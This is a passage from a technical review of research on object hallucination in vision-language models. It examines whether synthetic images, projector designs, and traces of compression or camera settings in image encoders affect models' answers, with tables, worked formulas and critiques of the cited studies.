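No published study seems to have repeated the matched comparison with VLMs and image generators from 2025 or 2026. This is a considerable limitation, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and the tested models from 2023. In HaloQuest, a benchmark of deliberately odd pictures, the difference between real and generated images is reversed.

Tu and colleagues come closest to updating these results, because they also generated test images with a newer model, FLUX.1-dev. On questions about objects from uncommon pairings, LLaVA-1.5 was right 94.3% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 51.3% with FLUX images. MiniGPT-4 was right 66.7% and 67.1% of the time, respectively. The generator may not explain LLaVA-1.5's drop, because their procedure for updating the test can also introduce new pairs of objects. Still, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy differed by 43 points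 between the two test sets, several times the synthetic gap, and the better generator did not noticeably improve either model's accuracy.

Research on written documents comes closer to holding content fixed, because the same words can appear in two visual forms. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about real document pages and artificial renderings of the same material. The models were less accurate on the renderings. So appearance still affects recent models' accuracy when the words stay the same. However, the two forms may differ in legibility, and wrong answers about a text are different from invented objects.

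Two other recent tests use altered or generated pictures without a matched natural set. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) tested models such as LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2 with questions about counterfactual versions of images from their training data, where the right answer is "no". Most of the models were right less than 70% of the time. Their errors were false "yes" answers, whereas LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL had tended to miss objects that were present in the copies of POPE. The editing removed the evidence for an object but left a familiar scene around it, so the errors may be due more to learned associations than to the images' origin.

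*Trick-or-Treat* (Willauer, 2026) paired real chest radiographs with synthetic photographs of patients and tested three frontier models. The models' answers included clinically significant findings that were not in the photograph in 25 to 37.5% of cases when the photograph was given alone, and in 45 to 57.5% when it was given with a radiograph that didn't match. The increase comes from the misleading radiograph. The study had no real photographs of the same findings for comparison, so it is unknown whether the photographs' synthetic origin contributed to the first figure.

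The most useful missing experiment is to relabel the synthetic copies of POPE's 500 photographs, which would show how many of LLaVA-1.5's 307 answers scored as misses were correct. This would be a modest task, since Neuhaus and Hein needed two people to relabel the originals. Gao and colleagues instead looked for the cause inside the models, by comparing how different projectors treat photographs and synthetic copies.

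## Does the projector amplify the difference?

Gao and colleagues proposed that the projector moves the tokens of synthetic images away from those of photographs, and that this shift causes the extra hallucinations.

### Two pairs of models

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on two pairs of existing VLMs. Both MiniGPT-4 models use BLIP-2's image encoder, but only one keeps BLIP-2's Q-Former. Both LLaVA models use a CLIP encoder, followed by a single linear layer in one and an MLP in the other. For each model, they plotted the distribution of distances between the tokens of photographs and those of their copies, then measured the synthetic gap.

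| Pair | Projector | Language model | Token distance | Synthetic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | Vicuna | larger | larger |
| MiniGPT-4 | no Q-Former | LLaMA-2-Chat | smaller | smaller |
| LLaVA | one linear layer | LLaMA-2-Chat | larger | 6.41 |
| LLaVA | MLP | Vicuna | smaller | 4.35 |

In both pairs, the model with the larger distance also has the larger gap. Gao and colleagues concluded that the Q-Former amplifies the gap and that a deeper projector reduces it.

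They describe the first comparison as turning off the Q-Former, but it is between two separately trained models with different language models. One language model handling synthetic images worse than the other can't explain both results, because the gap is larger with Vicuna in one pair and with LLaMA-2-Chat in the other. Differences in training could explain both. The LLaVA with Vicuna and an MLP fits the description of LLaVA-1.5, which was trained on 665,000 instruction examples, compared with 158,000 for the first LLaVA.

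Model size may matter as well. On the AMBER Score, the synthetic gap was 0.90 points for the 7B MiniGPT-4 and 5.16 for the 13B version. Gao and colleagues don't say which language model the 7B version used. If it used Vicuna with a Q-Former, then the two versions had the same projector design but different language model sizes, and their gaps differed by more than four points.

The LLaVA result also depends on the choice of score. The figures 6.41 and 4.35 are apparently drops in the AMBER Score, so each is half the rise in CHAIR plus half the fall in F1. The main results include two LLaVA models with the same two projector designs and nearly the same gaps, so their gaps can be split this way:

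| Model | Projector | Gap | Part from CHAIR | Part from F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First LLaVA | one linear layer | 6.57 | 1.25 | 5.32 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MLP | 4.27 | 2.45 | 1.82 |

In free descriptions, the first LLaVA, whose projector is a single linear layer, has the smaller gap. Its larger total comes entirely from the yes-or-no questions, on which its scores vary a great deal between papers. It also has the smaller gap on POPE, where accuracy on the random split falls by 2.4 points, compared with 5.6 for LLaVA-1.5. However, the first LLaVA answers "yes" to almost everything, so its accuracy has little room to fall. The claim that a deeper projector narrows the gap therefore holds for one composite score but not for the measure most closely tied to invented objects.

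### What projection can do to a small difference

A projector computes its output only from the encoder's output, so any information about an image in the projected tokens was already present, in some form, in the encoder's features. The projector therefore cannot create a generator's fingerprint, but it can change the fingerprint's size relative to the rest of the representation.

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the encoder's vectors for a photograph and its copy, and let $\delta = z_1 - z_2$. For a linear projector with matrix $W$ and offset $b$, the offset cancels:

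$$(Wz_1 + b) - (Wz_2 + b) = W\delta, \qquad \|W\delta\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i \cdot \delta)^2$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the encoder's space, and $W$ multiplies the length of any difference along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$. A difference along a direction with $\sigma_i = 4$ becomes four times as long, and one along a direction with $\sigma_i = 0$ disappears.

Suppose the encoder produced only two numbers per image, the first reflecting the animal shown and the second the image's origin. A photograph of a dog is at (1, 0), a photograph of a cat at (0, 0) and a synthetic copy of the dog at (1, 0.2). The two dogs are 0.2 apart, and the dog and cat photographs are 1 apart. Now take a projector that halves the first number and multiplies the second by four:

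$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The dog photograph moves to (0.5, 0), the cat photograph stays at (0, 0) and the synthetic dog moves to (0.5, 0.8). The two dogs are now 0.8 apart, while the dog and cat photographs are 0.5 apart. The dog photograph's nearest neighbour used to be its synthetic copy and is now the cat photograph.

This is the kind of amplification that Gao and colleagues have in mind, but a raw distance between tokens can't establish it. Doubling every entry of $W$ doubles every distance and leaves all the relations between images as they were. Distances also grow with the number of coordinates. In the 7B LLaVA-1.5, tokens go from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so if the typical difference per number stayed the same, the distance would double. Cosine similarity has its own problem, since a large offset $b$ shared by all tokens makes every pair look alike. A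 fairer measure compares the difference due to origin, $\delta_o$, with a difference due to content, $\delta_c$, on both sides of the projector:

$$A = \frac{\|W\delta_o\| \,/\, \|W\delta_c\|}{\|\delta_o\| \,/\, \|\delta_c\|}$$

In the example, the ratio of origin to content rises from 0.2 to 1.6, so $A = 8$. Gao and colleagues call their measure "relative distance" but give no formula for it, so it is unclear whether they normalised it in a similar way.

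A linear probe would miss this amplification because it tests whether a cue is readable, not how large it is, which is what $A$ measures. The matrix in the example is invertible, so a linear classifier for origin that works before projection has an equivalent with the same accuracy afterwards. Even a large $A$ might not affect the answers, because a language model trained together with the projector can learn to give the second coordinate less weight.

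An MLP projector stretches vectors by different amounts depending on where they lie, so $A$ can vary from one image to the next. A Q-Former averages over patches, which could favour a trace that a generator leaves equally in every patch. Plain averaging over 576 patches would preserve such a trace while shrinking patch-to-patch variation in content by up to 24-fold (the square root of 576) if the patches vary independently. Real Q-Formers learn how to weight the patches, so this is only a possible mechanism.

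Some systems rescale image features on purpose. *ForenX* (2025), a detector of generated images, adds a separate "forensics projector" to a VLM. A learned vector of 1,024 numbers multiplies CLIP's features one by one, enlarging some and shrinking others, and an additional training loss rewards detecting forgeries. This is evidence that a projector can strengthen origin cues when it is trained to. An ordinary VLM's projector learns from captions and questions about content, so its training doesn't directly reward strengthening those cues.

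### What projectors keep and lose

Several groups have measured how projection changes image features in general, but not how it affects differences in image origin. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang et al., 2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours among the encoder's features with its nearest neighbours among the projected tokens. About half the neighbours stayed the same for LLaVA and Idefics2, and about a tenth for Qwen2.5-VL. The highest overlap was 61.6%, for LLaVA with lists of 100 neighbours.

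In the example, the dog and the cat changed neighbours, but such a change isn't always harmful. The same researchers used photographs of birds to search for others of the same species, and counted how often a correct match appeared in the first five results. Projection lowered this share from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2, but raised it from 11.7% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, the model whose neighbours changed most. Its projector seems to have given species more weight. LLaVA's neighbours may have changed because its projector amplified a non-semantic trace, or because it lost fine detail. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether the new neighbours share a camera or a compression setting.

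*Lost in Embeddings* also reports how well a trained network can recover the encoder's features from the projected tokens. The average error on COCO photographs was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers normalised the features, so if they averaged the error over dimensions, as seems likely, always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. By that measure, LLaVA's features are about nine-tenths recoverable, while the result for Qwen2.5-VL is no better than guessing, which seems inconsistent with its improved bird search. The recovery network probably caused the high error. LLaVA's was a simple MLP and the other two were transformers, and when the researchers tried a transformer on LLaVA, its error rose more than fourfold. They acknowledge that the method can't separate loss in the projector from poor learning by the recovery network.

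Neither measurement shows which directions a projector stretches. *Seeing Before Answering* (2026) comes a little closer by comparing matrix entropy before and after an MLP. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the variation among images is spread over directions, so a fall would mean that the variation had become concentrated in fewer directions, but it wouldn't show what those directions represent.

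Linear probes on both sides of the projector do identify a property, but three studies that used them disagree sharply. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probed LLaVA for ImageNet classes. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) probed several VLMs for objects in Pascal VOC photographs and for bird species, and repeated the probing with shuffled labels to check that the probes weren't just memorising. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used artificial scenes containing one of 90 objects, or an arrow pointing in one of eight directions, at varying positions and sizes. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent.

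| Property | Model | Before projector | After projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class | LLaVA 13B | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Pascal VOC object | LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| Bird species | LLaVA-1.5 | 92.2 | 87.3 |
| Bird species | BLIP-2 | 92.0 | 93.2 |
| One of 90 objects | LLaVA-1.5 | 44.2 | 3.2 |
| One of 90 objects | Qwen2-VL | 44.6 | 65.9 |
| Arrow direction | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.6 | 11.7 |

The first two studies suggest that LLaVA's projector keeps nearly everything about objects and loses a little about fine distinctions. Fan and colleagues conclude that it destroys information irrecoverably, but their own data make that unlikely. Their linear probe identified which of eight directions an arrow pointed in with 11.7% accuracy, slightly below chance. Yet LLaVA-1.5 named the direction correctly 40 to 51% of the time in their main results, and 15 to 18% in a breakdown by position. The language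 model gets its information about the arrow only from the projected tokens, so if it can beat chance, those tokens must still contain the direction, and the probe missed it. Position and size varied widely in these scenes, which may have left the direction in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

Qwen2-VL's gain of 21 points is consistent with the rule that projection adds no information. Its projector is nonlinear and merges patches, so it can make information already present in its input easier to decode with a linear probe. It could do the same for a compression trace or a generator's fingerprint.

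### Noise and blur on both sides

The most relevant of these measurements to the amplification argument is a robustness test. Chandhok and colleagues damaged the Pascal VOC photographs with several kinds of noise, blur and artificial snow, then probed for the objects again. Such damage changes the pixels but not which objects are present, although heavy damage also removes detail. If a projector amplified non-semantic changes, the damage should reduce probe accuracy more after the projector than before it.

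| Model | Projector | Fall before projector | Fall after projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MLP | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | MLP | 7.6 | 8.4 |

The additional fall is between 0 and 0.8 percentage points. Chandhok and colleagues credit the Q-Former with making the BLIP models more stable than the LLaVA models, the reverse of what Gao and colleagues inferred. Chandhok's table doesn't really support that either, because most of the difference between the two families is already present in the encoders' features. Neither kind of projector seems to have much effect. However, a generator's fingerprint is subtler than snow, and these probes measured how well information about objects survives, not how large the trace of the damage became.

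### Where in the pipeline do errors arise?

If the projector caused much of the hallucination, improving the projector should reduce it. Jing and colleagues found that LLaVA's projected images had almost no similarity to the word embeddings of their own captions (cosines of 0.03 to 0.06), so they added a short training stage to align the two. POPE accuracy rose from 87.4 to 88.6% on the random split and from 86.6 to 87.3% on the popular split, but fell from 85.1 to 84.6% on the adversarial split. They suggest that object hallucination may have little to do with this kind of alignment and more to do with the encoder.

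Their argument against blaming the language model is weaker. When they replaced each image with a written list of its objects, LLaVA's language model answered 99.7 to 100% of the POPE questions correctly. But looking up a word in a list is far easier than finding an object in several hundred image tokens. The test shows that the language model can answer when it gets the information in words, but doesn't measure how well it reads images.

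Several later findings suggest that many errors arise when the language model reads the image tokens. Chandhok and colleagues' probes of LLaVA-1.5 identified dog breeds and bird species after the projector with an average accuracy of 88.0%, but the model's written answers were right only 27.3% of the time. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to wrong answers about colour, material and shape. They converted the image tokens at each layer of the language model into rankings of words, and checked whether the right word, such as "red", ranked above its alternatives in the region of the object. By their estimate, the tokens contained the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's, or 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for the probe's mistakes. Forcing LLaVA's language model to attend more to the object eliminated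 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence, compared with 12% of the rest.

The evidence is weaker for invented objects in captions. In *Revisit What You See*, Cho and Kim (2025) examined 190 points where Qwen2.5-VL named an absent object. At 63.2% of these points, the 50 most likely next words included an object that was in the picture. They take this as a sign that the model had the right visual information, but common objects are likely words in any caption. Removing the image at these points lowered the average score of the highest-scoring real object only from 32.00 to 30.26, and the absent objects scored higher than the real ones with or without the image. The language prior accounts for more of this result than the image tokens do.

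None of this rules out the possibility that the projector makes errors more likely, even errors that occur after it. In the example with the dog and the cat, the animal remains perfectly readable after projection, so a probe would detect it. A language model that relied on the larger of the two differences could still give a wrong answer, and an analysis like that of Veikherman and colleagues would classify the error as evidence encoded but unused.

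### What a clean test would look like

An experiment could isolate the projector by freezing one encoder and one language model, then training a linear layer, an MLP and a Q-Former between them on the same data, each with several random seeds. The test images should include photographs paired with synthetic copies, and the copies should be relabelled because the original labels may not fit them. The test images should also include photographs re-saved at different compression levels, since re-saving doesn't change the scene.

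One would then take four measurements. A linear probe for image origin, trained before and after each projector and tested on unfamiliar scenes, would show whether the cue remains readable. The ratio $A$ would show whether the cue had grown. The synthetic gap, counted in invented objects, would show whether the answers changed as the cue did. Finally, one would remove the origin direction from the projected tokens and, as a control, remove a random direction instead. If Gao and colleagues are right, the projectors with the largest $A$ should have the largest gaps, and removing the origin direction should shrink those gaps more than removing a random one. If all the projectors had the same gap, its cause would have to lie in the encoder, the language model or the images.

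No published study appears to have run this test, although separate studies have carried out each part of it. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) probes every layer of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder and the output of its patch merger, but the property it tests is surface slant. While developing LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues replaced the linear projector with an MLP, but they compared the two versions only on general benchmarks. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) trains only the projector, to reduce hallucination.

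The final step, removing a direction, can follow the method of a study on logos. In *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.6 reported text in about two-thirds of logos that contained none. They trained a probe on the projected tokens to predict these errors, then set the 32 most predictive coordinates to zero in every token, with 32 random coordinates as a control. The targeted edit substantially reduced the invented text, and the model could still read real text. Something in those coordinates therefore contributed to the errors, probably the identity of the brand, which is part of what the picture shows. Without a matching edit before the projector, we can't tell whether projection made the errors worse.

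Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the whole design in *Where Hallucinations Live*. They froze the CLIP encoder and the language model of LLaVA-1.6 and trained two projectors for 2,000 steps on the same 50,000 captions. One was an ordinary two-layer MLP. The other was a linear layer followed by vector quantization, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed-size learned list. Quantization is an extreme form of amplification because it turns two nearly identical vectors on either side of a boundary into unrelated entries.

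Hegde and colleagues then disturbed the image embeddings and tracked how the disturbance spread through the language model. With the quantized projector, it grew large in the early layers and persisted into the later ones. They did not see this pattern with the MLP, but they had already found it in several existing VLMs that quantize their images. In one of these, VILA-U, switching off attention in the first layer cut $\text{CHAIR}_i$ from 10.3% to 7.1%.

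This is good evidence that the choice of projector alone can change how a fixed language model handles disturbances to an image, but it falls short of the clean test in two ways. First, the disturbances were random noise and swapped images, and no probe tested whether an image came from a camera or a generator. Second, the two projectors differed in more than quantization, since one had a single linear layer and the other had two with a nonlinear function between them. A third version with one linear layer and no quantization would have separated these effects and also supplied the comparison with an MLP that Gao and colleagues needed.

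## Traces of compression and cameras in image encoders

A projector can only amplify a cue that the encoder's features already contain. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 image encoders for traces of file processing and of the camera. They found both, and showed that these traces can change which images an encoder represents as similar. They tested only the encoders, so their results show whether a cue is encoded and whether it affects the encoder's similarities, but do not address hallucination.

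### Encoders, settings and photographs

The 47 encoders belong to three families. Ramos and colleagues used the released versions without further training and took one summary vector per picture.

| Family | Encoders | Training signal | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vision-language | 24 | captions | CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 |
| Supervised | 11 | class labels from ImageNet | ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt |
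| Self-supervised | 12 | the images alone | DINO, DINOv2, MoCo v3 |

They studied four processing parameters, which someone can change after taking a photo, and eight acquisition parameters, which are fixed once it is taken. For each parameter, a probe has to pick the right value from a set of possible ones. The last column gives the accuracy of guessing, in per cent.

| Parameter | Values | Chance |
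|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution | 16.7 |
| Sharpening | none, or one of two strengths | 33.3 |
| Resizing | half, original or double size | 33.3 |
| Interpolation | four ways of computing new pixels when resizing | 25.0 |
| Camera make | 9 manufacturers | 11.1 |
| Camera model | 88 models | 1.1 |
| Smartphone model | 12 models | 8.3 |
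| Smartphone or other camera | 2 | 50.0 |
| Exposure time | 16 values, 1/1000 to 1/30 of a second | 6.3 |
| Aperture | 17 values, f/1.8 to f/11 | 5.9 |
| ISO speed (sensor sensitivity) | 16 values, 50 to 3200 | 6.3 |
| Focal length | 13 values, 4 to 200 mm | 7.7 |

Any existing picture can be re-saved, so the processing experiments use two standard datasets: ImageNet, and iNaturalist, which consists of plants and animals sorted by species. The acquisition experiments need photographs with known camera settings, so Ramos and colleagues collected FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, along with the settings stored in their files. They included at most ten pictures per photographer per month to keep any one person from dominating the data. For a second dataset, PairCams, they took 1,460 photographs themselves, capturing each scene with two different cameras.

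### Predicting compression, sharpening and resizing

For each processing parameter, the researchers gave every training picture a random value and trained a linear probe on the encoder's vectors to predict it. They then tested the probe on pictures processed in every possible way. The task is hard because the pictures already had an unknown history of compression and resizing, and each encoder's software resized them again to fit its input size before encoding.

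Contrastive encoders could still exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet when predicting JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. Interpolation was the hardest parameter to predict, but the best encoders were well above chance on it. A contrastive encoder with the ConvNeXt architecture was the most accurate on all four parameters. Supervised ConvNeXts also did well, and self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

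These parameters differ in how invisible they are. Ramos and colleagues describe their changes as subtle and often imperceptible, which is a fair description of JPEG quality between 75 and 95. Their sharpening formula is

$$\text{sharp}(I) = \alpha I + (1-\alpha)\,\text{blur}(I)$$

with $\alpha$ equal to 1, 2 or 4. Take a pixel next to an edge with a brightness of 120, where the blurred copy has 110. With $\alpha = 2$ it becomes 130, and with $\alpha = 4$ it becomes 150. The strongest setting quadruples the contrast of fine detail, and many people would notice. Halving a picture's width and height also discards detail for good. JPEG compression is therefore the best evidence here for a cue that viewers can't see, and also the most impressive result, since 80% is almost five times the chance level.

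The differences between families are harder to interpret, because the encoders differ in more than their training signal. All four supervised ConvNeXts take images 384 pixels wide, while the other seven supervised encoders take 224. A typical ImageNet photograph is about 375 pixels on its shorter side, so a ConvNeXt receives it at nearly its original size, while for the others it is shrunk and loses much of its fine pixel pattern. Input size may explain part of ConvNeXt's lead over the other supervised encoders. Training data also differs, since the contrastive encoders trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images and most of the others trained on ImageNet.

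### Why most of each photograph is hidden

Content and camera settings remain correlated in FlickrExif because nobody can retake the photographs with randomly chosen cameras. In the notes published with *FlickrExif*, Ramos and colleagues note that night-time photographs, for example, may tend to have high ISO values. A probe could then predict ISO by recognising night scenes, without using any trace of the sensor.

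To prevent this, they covered the central 90% of each photograph, leaving only a border. They chose 90% by testing how well encoders recognised ImageNet classes as the mask grew, and at that size accuracy was close to chance for all the encoders they tried. They also kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning one person's habits. The probes predicted camera settings more accurately when only 75% of the picture, or none of it, was hidden, which suggests that content had been helping.

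A border can still carry some content. The edge of a night photograph is dark, and a probe could use that darkness to predict ISO even if no encoder could recognise the scene. Some photographers add frames or watermarks at the edges. The mask makes the test much stricter, but it doesn't control for content as well as randomly assigning compression does.

Ramos and colleagues found that most contrastive encoders could still distinguish smartphone photographs from other photographs with over 70% accuracy (chance is 50%) when only the image border was visible. Supervised ConvNeXts also predicted acquisition settings well above chance. SigLIP, the self-supervised encoders and the other supervised encoders did so to a lesser extent.

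The order of cropping and masking could explain part of this gap between encoders. A common default shrinks a picture to 256 pixels on its shorter side and keeps the central 224 × 224, which for a square picture is the middle 87.5% of each side. A central mask over 90% of the area covers about 95% of each side, since $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. If the mask is applied before the crop, the crop falls entirely inside it and the encoder receives a blank image. CLIP's own software scales the shorter side directly to the input size, so some of the border survives. Masking before cropping would therefore put encoders that use the common default at a disadvantage unrelated to what they encode. This doesn't affect the processing results, which involve no mask.

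Another measurement uses no mask or trained probe. For each Flickr photograph, Ramos and colleagues found the ten most similar photographs according to the encoder and counted how many came from the same type of device, smartphone or other camera. The share was 70.1% for CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, 58.6% for a SigLIP encoder, and at most 58.0% for the four encoders from the other families. The photographs were not masked, so some of this comes from content, as people photograph different things with phones. But DINOv2 also groups pictures by subject, and its share was only 54.0%, so subject matter alone probably doesn't explain CLIP's 70%. The SigLIP encoder is smaller than the CLIP one and takes 256-pixel images, so differences in training may not explain the whole gap between them.

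### One query in five set-ups

To test whether compression also affects recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test picture (the query) with the most common class among the reference pictures closest to it. The classifier has no trained layer that could learn to ignore compression, so its answers depend directly on how similar the pictures are in the encoder's representation.

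Ramos and colleagues processed the reference pictures in five different set-ups. Suppose the query is a JPEG of quality 75 and the only alternative is quality 95. In all-diff, every reference picture has quality 95. In uniform, each reference picture gets a random value. The other three set-ups appear below, with the result for one real query that they use as an illustration. The encoder is a contrastive ConvNeXt-L, one of the most sensitive.

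| Set-up | References of the query's class | References of other classes | Right class among the 10 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | 75 | 75 | 4 |
| Pos-same | 75 | 95 | 8 |
| Neg-same | 95 | 75 | 2 |

The query and the subjects of the reference pictures are the same in all three rows. Only the compression changes, by amounts people can hardly see, and the number of correct neighbours goes from two to eight.

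A simple model explains why the set-ups differ. Let the encoder's similarity between two pictures be a part that depends on content plus a bonus $m$ if both have the same compression. Suppose that the closest picture of the right class has a content similarity of 0.60 to the query, that the closest picture of a wrong class has 0.58, and that $m$ is 0.05:

| Set-up | Right class | Wrong class | Nearest |
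|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | 0.65 | 0.63 | right |
| All-diff | 0.60 | 0.58 | right |
| Pos-same | 0.65 | 0.58 | right |
| Neg-same | 0.60 | 0.63 | wrong |

The bonus changes the order of the candidates only if one class gets it and the other doesn't. In all-same both candidates get it, and in all-diff neither does, so the order stays the same. Most robustness studies resemble all-diff, with references in one condition and test images in another, so they can miss this kind of sensitivity.

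The results for all the encoders are consistent with this pattern. All-diff and uniform gave similar accuracies, typically slightly below all-same. Pos-same and neg-same changed accuracy significantly for some encoders and some parameters. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the effect of interpolation was mostly insignificant. Contrastive encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some supervised encoders, mainly ConvNeXts. Self-supervised encoders were the least sensitive.

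The uniform set-up does little harm, which matters because Ramos and colleagues consider it the more realistic one. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class, so with six JPEG values, over 200 pictures of every class share the query's compression. The bonus from matching compression therefore helps right and wrong classes about equally. Even a strong trace in the features can do little harm if it is unrelated to the classes.

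Pos-same and neg-same are deliberately extreme. The researchers had to use each test picture's correct label to build a separate reference set for it. No single collection could be neg-same for every query of quality 75, because the images in each query's class would need quality 95 when that class is the right answer and quality 75 when it is a wrong one. Ramos and colleagues present these set-ups as corner cases that could arise for a particular image. For example, if a shop photographs its own shoes but uses suppliers' compressed pictures of hats, a customer's compressed photo of a shoe would be in roughly the neg-same position.

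Medical images offer a real example of features that follow an image's source. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examines encoders for microscope images of tissue and reports that their features cluster more by medical centre than by tissue or cancer type. Cancer type outweighed medical centre among the 50 nearest neighbours in only one of the encoders. However, hospitals stain tissue differently, so some of the differences between centres are plainly visible.

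In their later work on the origin of these traces, Stojnić and colleagues measure the effect as the gap between pos-same and neg-same accuracy. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, which had a normal accuracy of 78.2%, the gap was 2.7 percentage points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing. The gap adds the help from pos-same to the harm from neg-same, so the harm alone is probably smaller. A probe identified the JPEG value from the same encoder's features 37.3% of the time, more than twice the chance level. This encoder comes from one of the less sensitive groups, so the figures for CLIP should be higher.

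### The same scene through two cameras

A camera's trace is harder to control than compression, so the researchers took the PairCams photographs themselves. Each of the 730 pairs shows one object or scene from the same angle, photographed once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, using automatic settings and no flash. The older cameras date from 2004 to 2014. They apparently include a 2013 Motorola phone, listed with ten pictures, because the counts add up to 730 pairs only if it served as the older camera.

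The task is to match two photographs of the same scene, one taken with a smartphone and the other with an older camera. For example, if the query is a smartphone picture of a fountain, the right answer is the older camera's picture of that fountain. The other candidates show different scenes. In one version of the test, older cameras also took these, so every candidate differs from the query in camera type. In the other version, smartphones took them, so only the right answer differs from the query in camera type. The score is recall@1, the share of queries for which the most similar picture is the right one.

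All the encoders scored lower when the wrong candidates shared the query's camera type, even though only the correct candidate showed the same scene from the same angle. The drop was largest for contrastive encoders, whose recall could fall from near-perfect to below 0.85.

PairCams gives stronger evidence than the Flickr neighbours that encoders use the cue, because each scene was photographed with both types of camera, but weaker evidence that the cue is invisible. A person can often see the difference between pictures from a 2006 compact camera and a 2022 iPhone, which differ in colour, noise, sharpness and the handling of bright skies. Two devices, the iPhone XR and a Canon compact, took 580 of the 1,460 pictures, so the size of the drop may depend on this choice of cameras. The test is also close to the worst case, because the camera type always favours the wrong answers, as in neg-same.

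### From the encoder to a full model

A VLM does not answer questions by looking up neighbours, and its language model could learn to disregard a trace that the encoder supplies.

Another difference is that Ramos and colleagues tested CLIP's summary vector, whereas LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors. The patch vectors probably contain compression and camera traces as well, since the summary vector comes from the same layers, but researchers would need to probe them to confirm this and measure how strong the traces are.

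Ramos and colleagues found that SigLIP encodes less information about compression and camera settings than most other contrastive encoders. Qwen3-VL's encoder comes from the SigLIP family, so the CLIP results may overstate how much of this information models like Qwen3-VL encode.

Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested how mild JPEG compression affects full VLMs. They gave nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, the same pictures at a default JPEG setting and at qualities 70, 80 and 90. The ranking of the models on MME, the general perception benchmark, stayed the same except for one reversal, but it changed considerably on a task of judging which of two marked points is closer to the camera.

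Part of that change may be due to the small sample. The models' scores on the depth task all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 85, and five of the nine models are within two answers of one another, so one or two changed answers are enough to reorder them. Feng and colleagues attribute the instability to the task's need for fine visual detail, which is plausible, but a ranking doesn't show how many answers changed or in which direction. They did not measure hallucination.

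Their test resembles all-diff, because it changes the compression of the test pictures without tying it to particular answers. Under the similarity model above, such a change should do little harm even to an encoder with strong traces. A trace could make a VLM report a particular absent object only if it had learned to associate the trace with that object and the test included pictures with the trace but without the object.

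Much heavier compression does impair VLMs, but it does so by distorting details needed to understand the image. *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (2025) finds that models perform poorly on images compressed to less than 0.1 bits per pixel, which is less than 4 kilobytes for a 640 × 480 photograph. JPEG files of quality 75 are usually many times larger and keep nearly all of that detail.

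PairCams could support a direct test of hallucination. Annotators would list the objects that both photographs in a pair show, and researchers would ask a VLM about the same present and absent objects in each photograph. If the model reported an object that neither photograph contains, but only when shown the older camera's photograph, the scene alone couldn't explain the error.

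## Why encoders learn these traces, and how to reduce them

Ramos and colleagues could not say for certain why encoders contain traces of compression and cameras. A year later, Stojnić and colleagues, largely the same group, argued that the cause is a correlation between subject matter and camera settings in training data. In captioned web images, for example, photos of birds and kitchens typically have different exposure times, and photos of weddings and eyewear typically have different apertures. Training rewards an encoder for detecting anything that helps predict the label or caption, so it learns to detect the traces too. Traces are also simpler patterns than the subjects of the photos, and neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first.

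If this is right, training data with a stronger correlation between subject and trace should produce an encoder more sensitive to the trace. Stojnić and colleagues first compared existing encoders, then trained new ones on data in which they set the correlation.

### Measuring the correlation

Cramér's V measures how strongly two sets of categories go together, here an image's class and its JPEG settings. It is 0 if the class gives no information about the settings and 1 if the association is perfect. The standard formula compares the number of images in each combination of class and setting with the number expected if the two were unrelated:

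$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2=\sum \frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

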